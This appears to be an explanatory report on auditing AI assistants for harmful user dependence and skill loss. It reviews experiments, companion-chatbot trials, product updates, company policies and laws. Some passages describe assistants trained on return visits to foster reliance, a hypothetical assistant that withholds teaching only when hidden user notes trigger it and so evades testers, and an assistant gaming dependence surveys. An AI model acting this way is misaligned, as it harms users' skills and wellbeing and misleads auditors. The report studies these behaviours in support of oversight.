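A more direct way to measure skills is to randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant, then take it away and give everyone the same task. In a hypothetical trial, all the participants say at the start that they want to get better at writing messages. They spend eight weeks with an assistant that only answers, an assistant that teaches, or no assistant. Everyone then works without an assistant for two weeks, and judges score their messages out of 100 without knowing who was in which group.

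| | Before | Week 8, with any assistant | First day alone | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 50 | 80 | 40 | 43 |
| Teaches | 50 | 72 | 58 | 60 |
| No assistant | 50 | 53 | 53 | 54 |

This pattern would indicate harm. The answers-only group looks best while it has help, but ends up 17 points behind the group that had lessons, 11 behind the group that had nothing, and 7 below its own starting level. If its final score were 54, the poor first day would look like a brief adjustment. If it were 50, these users would have lost nothing but missed the improvement that lessons could have given them. To call any of this harmful dependence, the developer would also have to show participants the results and ask whether they accept the tradeoff.

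About 400 people per group need to complete such a trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but realistic.

Researchers could also ask users how much they would want to be paid to give up the assistant for a month, and how much they would pay to be rid of it or to have it limit their use. Carrying out a few of these deals at random gives people a reason to answer honestly. A high price for giving it up proves little by itself, because someone who can no longer write her own messages will value the assistant more. It is more worrying if that price rises over the months while users' unaided performance falls. Willingness to pay to be rid of the assistant is a clearer warning, since satisfied users have no reason to offer anything.

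### Working alone after AI help

The best evidence on skills comes from experiments that take AI away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more to do alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

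| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could meet that threshold by copying from the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed about a quarter of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people perform worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they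 give up sooner.

People's later performance seemed to depend on how they used the AI, which they chose themselves. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Those who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it, although both had practised without help. That gap presumably reflects the kind of person who ignores an available answer, and the advantage of asking for hints may have the same explanation.

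Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10–15 minutes of exposure, so their results can't show whether the effect would last until the next morning or grow over a year. Participants also had little at stake, since wrong answers and skipped problems didn't affect their pay.

A larger classroom trial by Bastani and colleagues points the same way. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), it gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted GPT-4 while they practised maths. They did 48% better in practice than students who never had access, but 17% worse in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to support learning partly reduced this harm. That may be the most useful result in this literature for an audit, because developers control the design. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* follows a commercial maths platform for eleven quarters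 after ChatGPT's release. It draws on millions of interactions and on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to AI and whether anyone supervised them. It found that students spent less time and learned less, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to short experiments, though nobody assigned these students to use AI.

Asking people whether they have learned something is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without it. The helped players finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for the others. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success higher than the other group did. Among the helped players, those who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation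 of −0.31), perhaps because weaker players relied on it more.

The effect might also build up. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a four-week study in which people judged news items before, during and after talking to an AI. Their accuracy on new items just after the conversation fell by 7.7 percentage points per week, compared with 3.5 points for items they judged before it. Tiredness could explain part of this, since people judged the items after the conversation late in each session. An auditor can reduce the effect of tiredness by testing people on a separate day.

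### A month with ChatGPT

Emotional dependence is harder to test than skill with fractions, so researchers mostly rely on questionnaires. The largest trial from a major AI company is one OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, practical or a free choice of topic).

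Heavy users tended to be lonelier, have less contact with other people, and show more emotional dependence and problematic use, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused these outcomes. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could have caused these changes.

In the randomised comparisons, after adjusting for time spent, people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) than those with text, and people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. This result was more surprising, because many would have expected an expressive voice to make people more attached.

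Adjusting for time spent makes this result hard to use in an audit. People given the engaging voice talked to it for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If a voice makes people dependent partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of the effect. It also compares people who differ in other ways, such as someone who talked for ten minutes because the voice was charming and someone who typed for ten minutes because he was lonely. An auditor would also want the unadjusted difference between the groups, because releasing the voice would increase the time people spend with the model.

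Two other features of the study could hide an effect. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so the baseline includes any attachment that formed in the first few days. Phang and colleagues also report that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited (39%) completed the study, and people who disliked the chatbot or became distressed may have dropped out. At that completion rate, a trial that needs 400 finishers per group has to recruit about 1,000 people per group.

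The results for practical use deserve more attention. Among heavy users, practical conversations were associated with greater emotional dependence than conversations on topics they chose freely. Fang and colleagues wonder whether this happens because people hand over decisions and lose confidence in their own judgment. If so, a company that looked for dependence only in intimate conversations would miss people who become dependent through asking for help with budgets or messages to dates.

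### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues fixed the amount of use and varied the model. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. To do this, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it generates text to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday over four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

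The earlier finding that people came to want the warmer chatbots more while liking them less rests on ratings from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions, and averaged 6 points higher with those versions over the month. Participants rated the warmer versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

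A developer who relied on first-day ratings would therefore choose a warm model because of an appeal that mostly fades. The setting users found most attractive was only moderately warm, and it also produced the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical chatbot released in 2025 was already not far below that level of warmth.

The researchers also sorted participants by how their responses changed over time. For 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. The evidence doesn't fully support that label. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a slight change counted as much as a steep one, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The differences between versions are more informative, since everyone faced the same ending. The warmer models put about 4 more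 people in every 100 into this group than the cold ones did. The difference was about 9 in every 100 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer model and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

In a behavioural check at the end of the trial, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The rate didn't differ significantly between warm and cold models overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Because participants couldn't choose how often to use the chatbot, the trial also can't show whether any of them would have struggled to stop.

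A month of conversations with warmer models had no detectable effect on wellbeing. For emotional health, plausible average effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm over that period. A few people could still have been seriously harmed, and some effects could take longer than a month to appear.

### Updates that users experienced as a loss

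Companies sometimes withdraw a chatbot's familiar behaviour without planning a study. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after an order from Italy's data protection authority. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated the removal as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Earlier studies had struggled to tell whether companion apps caused distress or attracted people who were already distressed. The regulator's order had nothing to do with how any particular user felt that week, so a sudden change in users' mood probably came from the update.

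The same research team later also studied the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a warmer model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes their analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed a loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". Many users said the chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

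These figures describe posts rather than people. Boles notes that Reddit users choose to be there and are more likely to be heavy users. The update may also have changed who posted. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 posts on a forum were negative before an update. If the unhappy users then posted four times as often and everyone else posted as before, the negative share would rise to about 37%, even if no contented user had become unhappy. The researchers could test for this by following the same accounts before and after the update.

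The studies are good evidence that some users were strongly attached, and that companies can hurt such users by suddenly changing a product. They are weaker evidence that the attachment itself was harmful, since people also grieve when they lose friends. Even the 30-day window is too short to show whether users later recovered and saw more of other people.

A company could learn much more from its next big update by giving it to randomly chosen users a month before the others. It could survey both groups, including users who haven't complained, and ask again after three months about mood, friends and use of other chatbots. Replika later let long-standing users switch back to the old behaviour. A company that offered this option to a random half of users could see who switched back and whether switching left them better off.

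### Benefits to lonely users

De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found companion apps reduce loneliness. Scientific American describes research in which many Replika users said the app supported them with existing mental health conditions and made them feel less alone. The same research also found an exchange in which the app told a user that it would be a good thing if they killed themselves.

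Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* compares the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, with those of similar people. The users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Choosing similar people removes some of the bias, but it can't account for events such as a divorce in the week someone downloaded Replika.

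The findings may conflict partly because researchers measure at different times. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one. This advantage shrank over the weeks, and a month of such conversations didn't improve their wellbeing. Studies that question people right after a conversation will therefore tend to find a benefit that may not appear a month later.

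Kirk and colleagues also studied different people, a cross-section of British adults, most of whom already had company, so a real benefit to a few isolated people might not show up in the average. To find out, researchers would have to recruit lonely people and randomly assign them to a companion app or a realistic alternative, such as joining a local group. Until someone does this over many months, it is plausible that companion apps help lonely people in the short run, but unproven that they make them lonelier in the long run.

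### Consent and the risks of withdrawal

A trial designed to detect harm may also cause it. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in, especially when researchers are looking for bad outcomes. Kirk and colleagues got approval from two ethics bodies, gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, provided weekly debriefs, and explained the purpose of the research at the end.

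Consent makes the sample less representative, since people who hide their use from their families may not volunteer. But companies already assign users at random to new versions to measure engagement. Adding a voluntary survey and a task done without the model to such a test creates little extra risk if the company would release both versions anyway. Testing a deliberately clingy version is riskier and needs a stopping rule and close monitoring.

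Withdrawal needs the most care because taking a companion away from someone who uses it to get through the night could be dangerous, as the reaction to the Replika update suggests. A developer can instead withdraw one function briefly, for example by asking volunteers to write their own messages for two weeks while everything else keeps working. Participants should be able to end the withdrawal at any time. If someone does, researchers should ask why and record both the decision and the reason.

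### When a dependence score becomes a target

If a company chooses versions by their dependence scores, the scores may improve without users' lives getting better. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 users score 1.3 on a five-point dependence scale and 50 score 4. The average is 1.44. If a new version drives those 50 to a rival app, the average among the remaining users falls to 1.3, and the company appears to have reduced dependence. To avoid this, it has to count everyone assigned to a version, including those who left.

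An assistant could also change how people answer questions about their dependence on it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer models moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points from "tool" towards "friend". A model that kept calling itself a mere tool might have the opposite effect, so users would report less dependence while asking for just as many messages.

Even without such tricks, repeated selection exaggerates progress. If a company tests five versions and releases the one with the lowest score, that score is probably low partly by chance. When half the variation between versions is due to chance, about half the apparent improvement will disappear in a new sample. The company should therefore measure the chosen version again on users whose data wasn't used to choose it.

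A dependence score is safest when used as a limit that a model version mustn't exceed, alongside measures that are hard to game in the same way. The most promising of these is how well users do tasks without the assistant. An assistant could still drill users on the test, but if the developer draws new tasks each time from what users said they wanted to learn, the easiest way to raise the score is to teach them those skills.

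## Who can audit, and what rules require

How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. A company can find out whether its users are losing skills because it can survey them, follow them for months and change which version they get. A university researcher with a ChatGPT subscription can do much less.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access to | Checks it allows | What it leaves open |
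|---|---|---|
| The released assistant | Behavioural tests, and trials with recruited volunteers | Why the assistant behaves as it does |
| Usage logs | Tracking repeated requests and return visits | What users can do without the assistant |
| Preference data and reward model | Comparing chosen and rejected replies, scoring matched pairs | Whether the model learned what the reward favours |
| Training set-up and saved versions | Training with and without a signal | How the company picked the version it released |
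| Launch records | Seeing which results decided a release | Effects that nobody measured |

Outsiders can do a fair amount with the first row. For example, a university could run the eight-week trial of message writing on two commercial assistants. It would learn which assistant left people better at writing, but not why, because the two products differ in thousands of ways. Either company might also change its model halfway through the trial.

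Launch records are short but could reveal a lot about why a company released a particular version of a model. A two-page memo might show that two versions did equally well on quality and that the company chose the one with more return visits. The public learned why OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 only from the company's own account and from employees who spoke to journalists.

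### What a finished model doesn't reveal

An outsider who finds a habit in 53% of replies can't tell whether the reward raised it from 2%, as in the earlier example, or whether the original model already had it at that rate. To find out, the outsider needs access to the original model, the reward model or both.

Outsiders also can't sample from the conversations that the developer used in training. Developers select those conversations, and Meta's team found that its selection had overrepresented role-play by a factor of four. Suppose an assistant keeps notes on each user and learned in training to stop teaching users how to write their own messages whenever the notes showed 20 earlier requests for ready-made ones. A tester who opens a new account for every test would never create such notes, so running 100,000 tests would be no better than running 100. More tests would help if the problem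 were rare but could occur in new accounts. An auditor with the training conversations could pick out those with long histories and test the model on them directly.

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can generate as many replies as they like without the developer's hidden instructions or filters. But they still don't know which conversations the developer used for training or which replies were rejected. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training because some developers also publish saved versions from several stages.

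### Pressure on internal auditors

Employees can have all the access in the table, but their employer may lose usage if they find a problem. Extra return visits appear on a dashboard within a week, while harm may take months to establish, so a manager acting in good faith who requires equally strong evidence of both will release the new version. OpenAI's delay in adding break reminders fits this pattern.

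Pressure can also take the form of a request to run the test again. Suppose a test catches a harmful version 80% of the time. If the company runs it once, the version has a 20% chance of getting through. If the product team may retest after each failure, up to three attempts in all, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-0.8^3=0.488$$

So the harmful version now gets through almost half the time, even though each test was honest. (This assumes that the errors are independent. If the test fails for the same reason each time, retesting changes less.)

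A company can reduce the pressure on an internal auditor by setting the test, the threshold and the number of attempts before anyone sees the engagement results. Someone outside the product team should decide what happens after a failure, and anyone who overrules the auditor should write down why. These steps help, but the company still pays the auditor's salary. An outside firm that hopes to be rehired next year has a milder version of the same problem.

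### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes that those who get real help will want ChatGPT to do more for them and will keep subscribing.

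The statement is reassuring about long conversations but not about reliance. A user who gets a finished message in 30 seconds, sends it and comes back the next day does well on every measure OpenAI mentions. The company also points out that its agent, which can book appointments and summarise an inbox, lets people reach their goals without opening the app. That may be convenient, but it means minutes of use can fall while reliance grows.

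OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes one called "No other objectives". The October 2025 version forbids a model from pursuing goals of its own, such as generating revenue for OpenAI or avoiding shutdown. In one example, a user is short of money and needs only coding hints and help with emails, so the model should tell them that the free plan may be enough.

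In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI described this rule as a commitment about training too, writing that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is much closer to what an audit of the objective examines, but what it rules out depends largely on how OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. If OpenAI infers benefit from users coming back, the commitment excludes very little.

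A model can also obey the rule while its training breaks the commitment, because training that rewards return visits can build reliance without giving the model a goal of its own. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. It also describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", so readers shouldn't expect it to contain the training recipe.

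The Spec's rule on respecting real-world ties is more specific about users. The model may not take part in a relationship that undermines someone's capacity or desire for human relationships, and it should help people manage by themselves instead of deciding for them. If a user asks "Should I break up with him?", the model should help them think back to when their feelings changed. The rule is less clear about a user who has already made the decision and just wants the model to write the next message.

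Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, addresses reliance most directly. It says Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. When giving emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about the person having other sources of help.

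Anthropic leaves Claude to infer, during a conversation, what reliance the person would endorse. This is close to an audit's second condition for harmful dependence, that informed users wouldn't accept the trade, but Claude does the checking instead of an auditor. Claude can notice when someone says they want to learn, but it can't observe that the same person writes worse messages than a year ago. Anthropic also writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, so it has the usual business reasons to want users to return. The company says its constitution plays a crucial part in training, but a reader can't tell from the document how Anthropic chooses between two candidate versions of Claude that both follow it fairly well.

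Outsiders have had some influence on these policies. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging complex conversations, and in October 2025 it set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to help define healthy use. It has also released a set of tests for compliance with the Model Spec. The published scores have improved over time, but OpenAI produced them itself. All of this work concerns how the model responds, and neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions an outsider who has examined the training rewards or the criteria for choosing model versions.

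Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science reviewed the wider industry for state legislators and concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting. If outsiders can't yet verify ordinary safety claims, they probably can't verify claims about training objectives either.

### How far the law reaches

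By the end of July 2026, JCOTS had counted almost 100 chatbot bills in American states that year and 16 states that had passed one. Most of this legislation concerns emotional and social risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusions, and ten of the bills that passed have specific provisions for minors. States focus on minors partly because a White House executive order discourages them from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety.

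California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. These duties could prevent serious harm, but they don't restrict the training objective, so a company could comply with all of them while rewarding its chatbot in training for return visits.

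JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features instead of content. It names four that researchers associate with emotional harm: sycophancy, design that makes a chatbot seem human, prolonging conversations, and weak ways of ending them. A regulator could test for most of these from outside the company, but an assistant can have none of them and still write every message for a user who wanted to learn how. JCOTS also recommends that the law require companies to be more transparent, which might eventually expose the incentives behind such features. It acknowledges that there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population.

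The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a designation that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks that arise from their algorithms, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing, and must explain the algorithms' design, logic and testing to regulators on request. A regulator could use this power to ask whether engineers had trained a system to bring people back.

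The Act doesn't forbid training that rewards user reliance, and an assistant falls under these duties only if it is part of a designated service. Companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have recently sold them related services, and its fee can't depend on the result, so it faces less pressure than an employee would. But the audit checks whether a company has met its duties under the Act, so an auditor could approve a careful risk assessment without scoring any pairs of replies.

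The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information from a company without accusing it of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. Full answers could show whether return visits influence which version of a chatbot a company releases. However, the inquiry sets no rules, and the Commission doesn't have to publish each company's answers.

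### The case against mandatory disclosure

Companies can reasonably object that their training objectives are trade secrets. Finding good weights for several rewards may take months of experiments, and a competitor could copy them in minutes. Even so, Han and colleagues published the weights for Meta's assistant, and the team behind Meta's characters published the engagement results of eight versions, though both teams chose what to reveal and didn't have to reveal everything. As a compromise, the Digital Services Act gives regulators the complete audit and risk reports but lets companies remove confidential details from the public versions.

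Preventing companies from gaming the rules is harder. If a law makes companies disclose any use of retention, a company could switch to a faster signal that predicts it, such as heart reactions. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover why the company chose each signal and what evidence it relied on. Regulators could also give less weight to the stated objective and more to how well users do without the assistant on tasks the company hasn't seen. This testing costs far more than filling in a form, so it makes sense to require it only of companies with very large numbers of users.

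Disclosure could become a ritual in which companies file long documents that change nothing. The best protection is probably to require companies to document decisions as well as descriptions. Before each release, the company would record what result on a reliance test would stop the release, and afterwards it would record the actual result. A test with a 5% false alarm rate should sometimes delay a harmless version. The chance of it raising no alarm in 60 releases is less than 5%, so if that happens, someone should check whether the test can detect anything.

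Nobody has shown that disclosing objectives makes users less dependent, which is also a good reason to wait for better evidence before legislating. But companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the question. JCOTS found a similar problem with social media, where voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and a lack of public data delayed action. Chatbots may be different, and JCOTS recommends reviewing the effects of any new law after it takes effect.

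A modest rule could start by requiring a company to publish one page for each major release. The page would list the user signals that influenced the release, how long after a reply the company measured each one, and which results it based the launch decision on. The company would keep its weights, data and reward model confidential but open them to an auditor chosen by the regulator.
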